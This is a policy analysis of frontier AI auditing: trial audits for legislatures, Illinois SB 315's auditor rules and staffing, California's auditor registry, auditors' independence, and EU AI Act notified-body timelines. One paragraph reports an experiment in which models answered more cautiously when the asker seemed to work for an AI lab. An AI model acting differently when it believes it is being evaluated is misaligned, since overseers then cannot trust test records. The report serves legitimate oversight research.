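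The Commission's own evidence only partly supported changing the law. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), stakeholders often wanted clarity about the rules more than new rules. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a small study from that autumn, drew on 15 interviews and a 15-person workshop, with participants including providers, deployers and civil society groups. It found broad support for the Act's objectives but also concerns about how to carry it out. A committee could afford to convene a similarly small and mixed panel.

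### Finding faults and proving there are none

Small trials are good at finding common faults. Suppose one firm in five would misunderstand a term in a bill. If eleven randomly chosen firms try to apply the term, the chance that at least one misunderstands it is 1 − 0.8^11, or about 91%. Trials also tend to reveal missing documents and duties assigned to the wrong party quickly, because either fault stops a firm from finishing the task.

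A trial in which no firm fails provides much less information. Even if all eleven firms succeed, the share of firms that would fail could still be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.76^11 is about 5%. The actual uncertainty is greater because the firms volunteer, and volunteers are probably better prepared than average.

Participants in a trial also have little reason to cheat. A company that faces no penalty can admit that its product falls under a definition, but after enactment it might redesign the product to avoid the duty. A committee can ask a lawyer to look for ways around the text, but this only partly corrects for the problem.

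Testing firms one at a time also hides shortages. Suppose there are three competent audit teams and each audit takes four months. A developer that tries out the duty alone will find a team, but if six developers need audits in the same four months, three will not get one.

### A trial audit of a frontier safety framework

A committee considering an annual audit like the one in Illinois could test it on a framework that a developer has already published under California's SB 53. The trial might last ten weeks, and two teams could audit the framework independently to see whether they reach the same conclusion.

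Each team would have four people: a specialist in testing models, a security expert, an experienced auditor from another industry and a lawyer. The committee would choose and pay them, so their fee wouldn't depend on the developer. An official from the agency that would receive the audit reports would also take part. The developer would have to volunteer, and in return would get a say in the drafting and a promise that the state would not use the findings to punish it.

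The auditors should get exactly the access that the bill provides. If the bill lets the developer keep documents on its premises and forbid copying, the same limits should apply in the trial. The auditors would examine a model already on the market, so no release depends on the outcome. A confidentiality agreement could protect trade secrets but, unlike METR's agreement with OpenAI, should not allow the developer to block a conclusion.

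In the first two weeks, each team lists the promises in the framework and marks those that a record could prove were kept. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* did similar work from public documents, matching passages from over a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to the safety measures in a draft EU code for general-purpose models. It did not try to judge legal compliance, which auditors need internal evidence to assess.

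The teams spend the next six weeks inside the company. They ask for proof of the same 20 promises, interview staff and repeat a few tests. A committee employee logs each request and how long the developer takes to answer. Because the trial lacks real cheating, the developer plants faults in copies of its records, such as a missing approval or a test report dated after the release. It tells only the committee where the faults are.

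In the last two weeks, the teams write separate reports and then compare them. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both teams missed. If one team finds 12 genuine faults, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists, they have found 16 different faults. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20, so about four remain undiscovered. This assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that one team finding a fault doesn't affect the other team's chance of finding it. If both teams mostly find the obvious faults, the true total will be higher.

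The committee should decide in advance which results would lead it to change the bill. Otherwise the bill's supporters and opponents can each interpret the trial to suit themselves. It might start with these:

| Result | Change to the bill |
|---|---|
| The teams disagree on more than 5 of the 20 promises | Require frameworks to specify tests, error margins and the scores that trigger action |
| The developer has no records for 3 or more promises | Add a duty to keep records, starting a year before the first audit |
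| The developer refuses a reasonable request or takes over two weeks to answer | Set a deadline for giving access, with a penalty |
| Both teams miss more than half of the planted faults | Narrow the conclusion that auditors must sign, or delay the audit duty |
| The official cannot tell from the redacted report what went wrong | Restrict what the developer may redact |
| Neither team finishes on time | Reduce the scope of the audit or allow longer for it |

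A ten-week trial is too long for the end of a legislative session, so a committee would need to run it before anyone introduces the bill. If the audit clause changes later, the two teams could at least repeat the desk work on the new wording in about two weeks.

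## Whether qualified and independent auditors will exist

The trial audit described above needs eight people. A statute that requires every large frontier developer to be audited every year depends on a much larger group. Together, its members must understand both auditing and frontier models, and they should have no stake in the companies they examine. Illinois will need such people from January 2028.

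### What Illinois requires of an auditor

At a committee hearing on 13 May 2026, the Illinois Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, said he saw nothing in SB 315 to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor, according to the newspaper group CNHI. Amendments the following week clarified who could conduct audits and what an audit should include. The radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, an industry group, still objected that private parties would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

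The Illinois General Assembly's final text requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have demonstrated competence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

The phrase about auditing standards comes from financial auditing, where it refers to rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting. An AI auditor can borrow many of these rules, but they don't define good safety practice at a frontier developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for such audits. SB 315 partly avoids this problem because the auditor mostly checks the company against its own published framework.

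The competence requirement includes experience of "employing or contracting with" people who know about the safety of frontier models, so a firm could try to meet it by pointing to a consultant it once hired. The audit section does not require any official to approve the auditor in advance, so the state would have to dispute the developer's choice afterwards.

The Act also does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count. It is less clear whether an evaluation laboratory's free use of the developer's models would count, or an accounting firm's commission from selling those models to its clients.

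The ban applies to the auditing organisation. For individual staff, the Act requires the report to list who took part and to disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved". This suggests a person with a conflict may work on the audit as long as the report discloses it. A strict reading would make the audits more independent but exclude many of the people who could do them.

### Testing a model and attesting to what a company did

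Testing a model means giving it tasks and measuring how it performs, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Attesting means examining evidence that a company did what it promised, then signing a conclusion. SB 315 requires an attestation, but most outside work on frontier models so far has been testing.

Take again a framework that promises to test, before release, whether each new model can help with biological weapons. Suppose it also requires a named safety officer to approve the release of any model that scores above 20%. A tester would run the questions and report a score of, say, 26%. An auditor would look for the company's test record and check whether the tested version was the one the company released. She would then find out when the officer approved the release and what he had seen by then, and repeat these checks for a sample of other releases.

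The two methods can give opposite impressions of the same company. If the officer approved the release after reading about the 26% score, the company kept its promise, however dangerous the model is. If nobody ran the test until a week after release, the company broke its promise, even if the model scores only 5% and is harmless.

Brundage and colleagues describe several ways an accurate test of one model can mislead people about the company. The company may run internal models with wider permissions than its public product. It may relax a filter after the test, or combine parts that are safe on their own into an unsafe system. It may protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights exposed. An auditor has to check for all of this by reading internal records and interviewing staff.

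An attestation is only as good as the tests behind it. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) reports an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person asking appeared to work for an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but it could make a company's own test records look slightly better than its customers' experience. An audit team therefore needs someone who can judge whether a test is sound, even if the team never runs one.

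### Accounting firms, evaluation laboratories and standards bodies

In an article in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski compare SB 315's requirements with the organisations that might do the work. They co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they would benefit from demand for audits, but their comparison is useful.

Large accounting firms already know how to audit an organisation against a stated set of controls, and they can hire technical staff. The Malackowskis think the hard part will be fitting expertise in frontier models into an audit method that still satisfies the rules on independence and evidence. The partner who signs the report has to know when a technical specialist's answer is inadequate. Accounting firms may also have to stop doing other work for the AI developers they audit.

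Evaluation laboratories have the technical knowledge, but they mostly test models. Many also have research relationships with the developers. The Act forbids a financial interest, which a joint research project need not create, so the Malackowskis go too far when they say these relationships are the one arrangement it forbids. Still, a laboratory that relies on a developer for funding or free access would be taking a legal risk.

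Standards bodies are the weakest candidates for auditors because they write methods for others to apply and do not normally sign audits. Their methods for AI are also incomplete. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* calls NIST's 2023 risk management framework the only generally recognised one for AI. That framework is voluntary, and NIST is updating it.

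The obvious solution is for an accounting firm to lead the audit, with specialists working under it. Brundage and colleagues expect such arrangements to be common in the near to medium term. They also foresee an abuse where the lead auditor is a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. SB 315 requires the lead auditor to sign the results, which should help. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring a signature improves results.

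In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. A specialist firm that audited only frontier developers, all paying the same fee, would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. There may not be ten covered developers in the world. A large accounting firm would stay under either limit because AI audits would be a tiny part of its income. A strict limit would therefore favour the firms with the least technical knowledge, unless the specialists found other kinds of client.

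### How deep the audit has to go

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four levels of assurance, meaning how confident an auditor can be in the conclusion. Some of its nearly 50 authors work for organisations that could carry out or promote frontier AI audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom. Others are from GovAI, a research centre that has also studied how outsiders could review a company's compliance with its own safety framework.

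| Level | Time needed | What the auditor can see | Feasible when, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some internal information, key staff | Already |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Safety documents, decision records, some logs, staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| 3, high | Several years, continuously | All models in full, detailed records of computing use | Not yet |
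| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect a company that is actively lying | Not yet |

Audits at the lower two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first level 1 audits.

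SB 315 does not specify how confident the auditor must be. The access it grants and its requirement for a "detailed assessment" of internal controls suggest something like level 2. But it would be hard to prove that a developer broke the law by buying a quick audit that covered every heading. The drafters could have avoided this problem by naming a level of assurance, or at least by requiring the auditor to state one in the report.

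A deeper audit will require money, records and access to the developer's staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies, says that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily", he says. SB 315 gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews. A cooperative developer will arrange interviews anyway, and a court might read the clause to include them. A drafter could remove the doubt by adding the word "staff".

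### A staffing estimate

A committee can estimate whether there will be enough auditors by comparing the working days that the audits need with the days that qualified people can supply:

Days needed = developers covered × person-days per audit

Days available = qualified people × share without a disqualifying tie × days each can give in a year

The values below are illustrative assumptions. Suppose the Act covers eight developers. Brundage and colleagues name seven large companies as examples of companies with safety policies, though some of these may fall outside the legal definition and other companies may grow to meet it. If each annual audit takes ten people twelve weeks, or 600 person-days, the eight audits together take 4,800 person-days a year.

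Suppose 100 people know enough about frontier safety to judge a developer's practices and would consider doing so. For any given developer, 40 of them have no disqualifying tie, and each can spare 60 days a year from other work. Those 40 can supply 2,400 days a year, half of what the audits need.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Middle value | Range tried | Days available, as a share of days needed |
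|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 8 | 5 to 10 | 80% down to 40% |
| Person-days per audit | 600 | 100 to 1,500 | 300% down to 20% |
| Qualified people | 100 | 50 to 300 | 25% up to 150% |
| Share without a disqualifying tie | 40% | 20% to 80% | 25% up to 100% |
| Days each person can give | 60 | 30 to 120 | 25% up to 100% |

Doubling any of these numbers either doubles or halves the ratio, so the result depends most on the assumption with the widest plausible range, which is the length of the audit. If five people could do a light audit in four weeks, there would be three times as many auditor-days as needed. If an audit took twelve people 25 weeks, it would use 1,500 auditor-days, and four-fifths of the work would not get done.

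SB 315 fixes the number of audits but not their depth, so auditors can respond to a shortage by doing less work on each audit. With 2,400 days available, each of the eight developers could still have a 300-day audit, half as long as it should be. Auditors would sign every report, and a legislature that counted only missing audits would conclude that there were enough auditors.

The estimate also assumes that every day of the audit needs a frontier specialist. Accountants and lawyers can do much of the work, such as checking dates and approvals. If only 200 of the 600 days need a specialist, the total requirement is 1,600 specialist days. Specialists can supply 2,400, so there is no shortage. This is the best argument for letting accounting firms lead. A committee could test it by asking an accounting firm to mark the promises in a published framework that its ordinary staff could check.

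Even if there are enough auditors in total, there may be too few with a particular skill. Chiodo argues that if a role on the development team has no counterpart on the audit team, nobody can audit that role. Suppose eight developers each need an audit that takes 40 days of a biological weapons expert's time, or 320 days in total. If only five such experts are independent and each can give 60 days, they supply 300. Seven developers could get a complete audit, and the eighth would have to wait or go without the biological weapons part.

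The proportion of people without a tie depends heavily on how the law defines a tie. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier experts own shares in frontier companies, and that excluding all of them could leave too few auditors. People who have left a company that is still private may also find it hard to sell their shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the audited company, and that everyone else should disclose what they hold. Under that rule, most of the 100 people could take part in some role. If a statute instead excluded anyone who owned shares in any frontier developer, the proportion might fall to 20% or less.

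SB 315 has no such wider exclusion. An expert with shares in one developer could therefore audit its competitor and might profit from a damaging report. To prevent this without leaving too few auditors, a drafter could bar experts with shares in a competitor from leading the audit, as with shares in the audited company.

A committee could replace the assumptions with evidence by asking each likely auditor for the names of the people it would use, their skills, their ties to each developer and the days they could commit. It should then count each person only once, since three firms may plan to hire the same biologist. Brundage and colleagues recommend regular public reports on how much audit capacity exists and how fast it is growing. They warn that impossible demands encourage auditors to cut corners.

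More people could qualify fairly quickly. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills and could use the income. But some qualified auditors may still refuse the work. An audit firm is far smaller than the companies it examines, and a lawsuit over a critical report could cost it much more than it earned from the audit. The firm has the most to lose when it audits the riskiest systems. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice.

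### California's credentials without a mandate

California set rules for auditors first, in two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires any developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 creates a public registry, and from 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The law firm article on Mondaq defines such an audit as one of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Auditors cannot evaluate their own earlier work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the same company within the previous 12 months. Accountants in good standing count as meeting some of the independence and reporting rules.

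To register, auditors list their certifications, describe their services and file a standard procedure, which proves little about their skill. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier, the IVOs, which must demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The bill also requires the state to consider whether an applicant has staff with enough technical knowledge and is free of control by the companies it assesses, though it explicitly allows those companies to pay the IVO.

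Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought some of the dates forward.

| Step | Date in the law | Date under the order |
|---|---|---|
| State publishes criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Registry of auditors opens | 1 January 2029 | 1 May or 1 December 2027 |
| Unregistered auditors must stop | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The article on Mondaq gives both dates for the registry, so auditors should check the order itself before planning around the later one.

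The change matters for Illinois because California's criteria are now due eight months before the Illinois audit duty begins, rather than on the same day. An auditor that California has designated as an IVO could use that designation as evidence of competence in Illinois, and developers would have a list to choose from. But California must still examine applications after it publishes the criteria, and neither law sets a date by which the first IVO must exist.

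One weakness of California's approach is that nobody has to buy the audits. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to. If a state-approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A firm deciding whether to train 20 AI auditors will want stronger evidence of demand. Illinois may provide that demand while California works out who is qualified.

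Running such a scheme costs money even if few auditors join. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the responsible agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That is at least five times the first-year cost that Virginia's officials estimated for their own licensing proposal.

The shortage of experts may also weaken the rules. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. This makes auditing more attractive to people who hope to work for a developer later, but they may hesitate to criticise a future employer.

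### Whether a mandate creates a profession

The Malackowskis believe the lack of auditors is no reason to delay legislation. They see a precedent in the United States after the crash of 1929, when Congress passed the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934. A profession with independence rules and documented methods then grew up around the duty to have company accounts checked. Firms will not train people for audits that nobody has to buy, so the profession may never form if legislatures wait for it.

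The history supports the Malackowskis less than they suggest. Financial audits were already decades old when the Acts passed, so the Acts gave an existing trade more work and stricter rules. Their other examples are Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in 1894 to test electrical products, and the Chicago Board of Trade's system for grading grain. Both began with private demand and a method of measurement. The Malackowskis themselves say that measurement comes first and the profession forms around it. By that account, Illinois should have had a method before it required the audit.

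A more recent mandate did produce audits on time. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. Its duties began to apply to the first platforms in August 2023, but the Commission did not adopt detailed rules for the audits until October. The first reports still came out in late 2024, and large accounting firms signed many of them.

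This is decent evidence that existing firms will adapt when the law creates a market, so Illinois will probably have at least some auditors in 2028. It is much weaker evidence that their audits will be good, since a firm can sign a report before its profession has agreed on what makes a report good. Platform audits also don't require anyone to judge whether a model could help build a biological weapon.

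### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy researcher Keller Scholl expects plenty of auditors to appear and thinks competition will make them lenient. He compares them with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If one agency's staff doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival. An agency that insisted on accuracy would have lost business immediately.

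Scholl thinks AI customers may not correct this. Someone who buys a building wants a strict fire inspection because their own property could burn. But a company that buys access to a model may prefer a developer with a lenient auditor, because the company gets new features sooner and other people bear most of the risk of a catastrophe.

He is criticizing a proposal by Fathom, which the Office of Senate Floor Analyses names as the source of SB 813. Developers who chose to join would receive some protection from lawsuits. The danger should be smaller in Illinois, because its audit is compulsory and produces a report that names the staff and states the method, and SB 315 gives no legal protection for a good result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year.

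Other evaluators besides METR's Rif Saurous feel this pressure. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, on what evaluators tell her: "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". SB 315's ban on payment that depends on results does not relieve this pressure, because an auditor who expects to lose next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed.

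If a public body assigned auditors, companies could not shop around for them. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the reward for developing better methods, which is the main advantage supporters claim for a market. If auditors were paid from a fund to which companies and governments contribute, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, developers would no longer pay them directly. But auditors could still become friends with the people they examine, which Chiodo worries about if they get a desk in the developer's office and go to staff drinks on Fridays.

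Easing the shortage of auditors can also make leniency worse. When only two firms can do a competent audit, a developer that dislikes one firm's conclusion has only one other to turn to, and training more auditors gives it more choice. But scarcity limits the developer's choice only if somebody keeps incompetent auditors out. Otherwise the developer can hire a less competent and less demanding firm. SB 315's loose competence requirement is therefore a problem for auditors' independence as well as their skill.

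### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides predict different outcomes once audits begin. If mandates create a profession, the number of qualified, independent auditors should rise between 2026 and 2029, and audits should become longer and more alike. If Scholl is right, developers that receive critical reports should change auditors, and the new auditors should find fewer problems at the same companies.

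The Illinois reports will show part of this, since each must describe any material deviations, the method and the people involved. But eight developers would produce only 16 reports in two years. If three developers changed auditors and received more favorable reports, the reason might be that they had fixed the problems.

Repeating some audits would give better evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access. Suppose the state did this for four developers a year, choosing and paying the second auditor itself. If the auditors chosen by developers found nine material deviations and the state's auditors found ten, the method of payment would seem to matter little. If the first group found three and the second found ten, Scholl's explanation would become much more likely, provided that both groups were equally skilled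 and had the same time.

Before it votes, a legislature could test whether a developer's power to rehire auditors changes what they report, by changing one detail of the ten-week trial audit. One of the two teams would learn at the start that the developer will decide whether to hire it again, while the committee would guarantee the other team its next contract. The developer has already planted faults in the records, so the committee could compare how many each team found and how many each reported. One trial would prove little, because one team might just be better. Several trials, with the roles assigned by lot, would start to show whether the power to rehire has an effect.

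## How long it takes to get notified bodies working

Illinois lets developers pick their auditors without official approval. In the EU, a company that wants to certify high-risk AI systems must convince a public authority that it is competent and independent before it can take clients. This check should keep out unqualified firms that could work as auditors in Illinois, but each month it takes leaves manufacturers one month less to get certified.

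### Which systems need a notified body

Most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance, so the demand for notified bodies comes from biometric systems and from AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, lists codes for these types of system, and a notified body may assess only the types for which it holds codes. Three codes cover biometric systems for remote identification, sorting people into categories, and emotion recognition. Another eleven cover AI in products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The regulation removed machinery from this group, and the Commission will write AI requirements into the machinery rules instead.

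Eight further codes describe the technology. A body would need a medical code and the code for generative AI to assess a diagnostic device built on a frontier model. If the device acts as an agent, the body might also need the code for emerging technologies. A body whose only technology code is for images could not assess the device. A legislature that wants to know whether there are enough bodies therefore has to count them code by code.

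Whether a medical device needs a notified body depends mainly on its risk class. The tables in Jacobs and colleagues show that most class I devices, the least risky, do not need one, while devices in the higher classes generally do. They also found a gap in the rules that lets makers of custom-made devices mostly skip outside assessment, even when the device is dangerous. The AI inside such a device then doesn't count as high-risk, so none of the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to it.

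A frontier developer that builds a biometric system on its own model may deal with the Commission instead. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and the EU's legislators want the Commission to be responsible for any outside assessment these systems need before sale.

Late technical standards increase the demand for notified bodies, because makers of biometric systems cannot assess their own systems without harmonised standards or common specifications to apply. Some product laws, including the one on toys, also let manufacturers avoid an outside assessment by following standards. The AI Act allows this for a product with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer also applies standards or specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for the system.

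Assessments also take longer without standards, because the notified body has to work out for itself what would count as compliance. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 40 makers of biometric systems. With standards in place, ten of them choose to use a notified body and each assessment takes 100 working days, for a total of 1,000. Without standards, all 40 need a notified body and each assessment takes 150 days, for a total of 6,000. Demand rises sixfold because four times as many makers need an assessment and each one takes 50% longer.

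Each certificate will also take more of the notified body's time under the new law. The final text requires an assessment of the manufacturer's quality management, an examination of the AI system and continuing surveillance, which together make a certificate worth more. Jacobs and colleagues had objected that some product procedures examine the product but ignore how the manufacturer manages quality, which matters for AI systems whose behaviour changes over time. They also feared that the Commission's proposed correction would allow an assessment of the organisation with no examination of the system.

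### From a national law to the first client

The designation process involves several institutions, and most of them have to wait for someone else.

| Step | What must happen first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The member state names a notifying authority | Usually a national law or decree | Due by 2 August 2025 |
| The body applies, listing the codes it wants | The authority and the codes must exist | Up to the body |
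| An accreditor or the authority checks the body's competence | Accreditation can start early; the authority's own check needs an application | No fixed limit |
| The Commission and other states may object | The authority notifies them of its decision | Two weeks with an accreditation certificate, two months without |
| The Commission lists the body | The authority's notification | No fixed limit |
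| The body assesses its first client | The objection period must end without an objection | Months for each system |

A notifying authority is the public body that assesses, designates and monitors notified bodies. Under Article 30 of the AI Act, which DATUREX's *Notification procedure* reproduces, it may notify only bodies that have already satisfied the Act's requirements, so it cannot provisionally approve a candidate that is still hiring. The candidate earns nothing from third-party conformity assessments until it is notified, because only notified bodies may carry them out (Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*).

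Accreditation is the only large step that doesn't have to wait for the notifying authority. In each member state, a national accreditation body checks whether certifiers, laboratories and inspectors meet international standards. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation is the preferred way for a notified body to prove its competence. Europe's accreditors have already agreed that EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, suits bodies that follow the AI Act's own procedure. Accreditors therefore know what to require of certifiers, although certifiers don't yet have a harmonised standard for assessing AI systems. An accreditation certificate also shortens the objection period by about six weeks.

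Candidates can train staff in the meantime, at their own expense. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the British certifier BSI has been building its AI capacity since March 2021, a month before the Commission proposed the Act. At an event RAPS covered, a director at the German certifier TÜV SÜD said his company had set up internal processes and trained staff, but was waiting to hear which authorities it would deal with. Large certifiers can carry these costs for years, but a small specialist firm probably can't, even though it might know more about AI.

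### The medical-device precedent

The EU had recently gone through this process with medical devices. Its 2017 Medical Device Regulation replaced older rules and required every notified body to seek a new designation. Bodies could apply from late November 2017, and the first, BSI's British arm, received its designation about fourteen months later, in January 2019.

The new rules were due to apply in May 2020, but the EU postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. Devices certified under the old rules needed new certificates by May 2024, and there were too few notified bodies to issue them in time. In March 2023, the EU extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided their manufacturers had started the process by certain dates.

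The number of bodies did grow, reaching 51 by October 2025 according to BVMed's *Simplification* (2025), with almost all of them authorised for codes related to medical software. BVMed represents German medical technology companies and was asking for at least 24 more months before the AI Act applied to their products, so it had no reason to exaggerate the number of bodies available. But reaching that number took eight years, and Medical Device Network quotes the Norwegian certifier DNV as calling capacity "already stretched".

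Almost all of this information was available when legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024. Yet the Act's rules on notified bodies began to apply in August 2025, and its duties for biometric systems were to follow in August 2026. That left twelve months to designate the bodies and certify the systems, although the first medical designation alone had taken fourteen months.

The comparison is inexact, and some differences favour the AI Act. Medical device law requires a joint team of experts from the Commission and other member states to inspect each candidate body, a step the AI Act leaves out. The medical bodies also had to recertify a large stock of older devices, whereas the AI Act exempts most systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. But the medical bodies had decades of experience with devices, and nobody has comparable experience of certifying AI.

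### National authorities

The process under the AI Act stalled at the first step. In May 2025, Kroet found in *Three months before deadline, EU countries not ready for AI oversight* that it was still unclear in at least half of the member states which regulator would oversee companies, but an AI Office official guessed that 95% of the states had chosen a structure and begun to appoint their authorities.

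States that had chosen a structure often had not yet set it up. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, checked public sources a week before the August deadline and found that 21 of the 27 states had not submitted a national law to implement the Act, and 13 had not announced any authorities. Her count may slightly understate progress because it could not include decisions that governments had not yet published. In September, Ireland named 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few fully ready states, according to Kroet (2025), in *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*.

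But those 15 bodies supervise products already on the market. A certifier needs a notifying authority, and Ireland relies on two ministers and two regulators for this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, tracks both kinds of authority. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, it found that nine states had designated both. Another twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither.

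Which states are late matters more than how many. A certifier normally applies in the country where it is established, and the big certifiers are concentrated in a few countries. TÜV SÜD is German, and in June 2026 Germany's bill still had to pass both chambers of its parliament. BSI serves the EU through its Dutch company, and the Netherlands had only published a draft. DNV has its headquarters in Norway, where the Act did not yet apply. Cyprus, Malta and Lithuania were ready, but few manufacturers would look there for a notified body.

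### Team-NB's warnings

The most persistent complaints about how long this takes have come from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. Its April 2025 position paper, *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, already called the timelines tight and asked member states to coordinate their designations.

In October 2025, it told the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). It also described how unclear rules could worsen the shortage. Developers who don't understand the rules submit incomplete applications, and the bodies then have to ask for clarification and review the files again, which leaves them less time for other clients.

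Team-NB issued its second warning in May 2026, after negotiators agreed to postpone the rules. It argued that an extra year for medical devices did not make up for the almost two years that legislators had let pass "largely unused". Designation could begin only after the EU and the member states adopted implementing acts, which Team-NB thought might happen in early 2027 if they moved quickly. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess all the devices. Team-NB expected bottlenecks towards the end and, if policies did not change, a "failed implementation" of the Act for medical devices.

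Team-NB's members sell the assessments, so a legislature should consider their financial interest when weighing its requests. In October, it asked for less detailed requirements on staff qualifications, reimbursement of notified bodies' rising costs, and reuse of the existing designation system. All three would help its members, and the last would give them an advantage over new competitors. Some would also save time, but a shortage of notified bodies gives Team-NB a convenient argument for lowering the standard they have to meet.

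Its claim that national authorities were set up late is well supported. Pinto and the Future of Life Institute independently reached similar conclusions. In the recitals of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the late establishment of these authorities was one reason for the postponement, and that delays in setting up conformity assessment have made compliance more burdensome than expected.

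Team-NB's claim that no designation could start before 2027 is weaker. The main obstacle at EU level was the lack of codes defining what each body may assess, and the amending law supplied these when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The remaining obstacles are mostly national, so designation could start earlier than Team-NB claims in Denmark or Italy, which have notifying authorities, and later in Belgium or Austria, which had not appointed any as of June.

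The Commission has to publish an up-to-date list of the bodies designated under the AI Act and the activities each may perform, which could settle how many bodies exist (DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*). If Team-NB is right about the sequence, that list must have been empty in May 2026. The number of bodies listed for each code is worth tracking as the start dates approach.

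### Working back from the start dates

The critical path is the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. A delay to any of these steps delays the end by the same amount, unless a later step goes faster. Here the chain ends when a manufacturer receives its certificate. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for biometric systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, and counting back from those dates gives the latest date for each earlier step.

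Nobody knows how long designation and assessment will take under the AI Act, so the table shows three pairs of assumed durations. The slowest pair assumes that designation takes fourteen months, as the first medical designation did. The other durations are guesses. Designation time includes the objection period.

| Designation + assessment | Biometric: body applies by | Biometric: body takes clients by | Products: body applies by | Products: body takes clients by |
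|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 months | 2 December 2026 | 2 June 2027 | 2 August 2027 | 2 February 2028 |
| 9 + 9 months | 2 June 2026 | 2 March 2027 | 2 February 2027 | 2 November 2027 |
| 14 + 12 months | 2 October 2025 | 2 December 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The notifying authority must be in place by the time the body applies. It must finish its own work at least two weeks before the body can take clients, or at least two months if the body has no accreditation certificate.

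If the implementing acts arrive in early 2027, as Team-NB hopes, the timeline in the middle row barely leaves enough time for products. In the slowest case, bodies should have applied in June 2026, before the EU had adopted the amending law. A designation that takes fourteen months from February 2027 would end in April 2028, leaving four months to assess every device.

For biometric systems, only the fastest row gives bodies an application deadline later than the amending law, and that deadline is 2 December 2026. A state that passes its law in early 2027 would miss it. Biometric systems therefore seem to be at greater risk than the medical devices that Team-NB writes about. Harmonised standards would let most makers of biometric systems assess themselves, but the standards would have to be ready before the notified bodies are.

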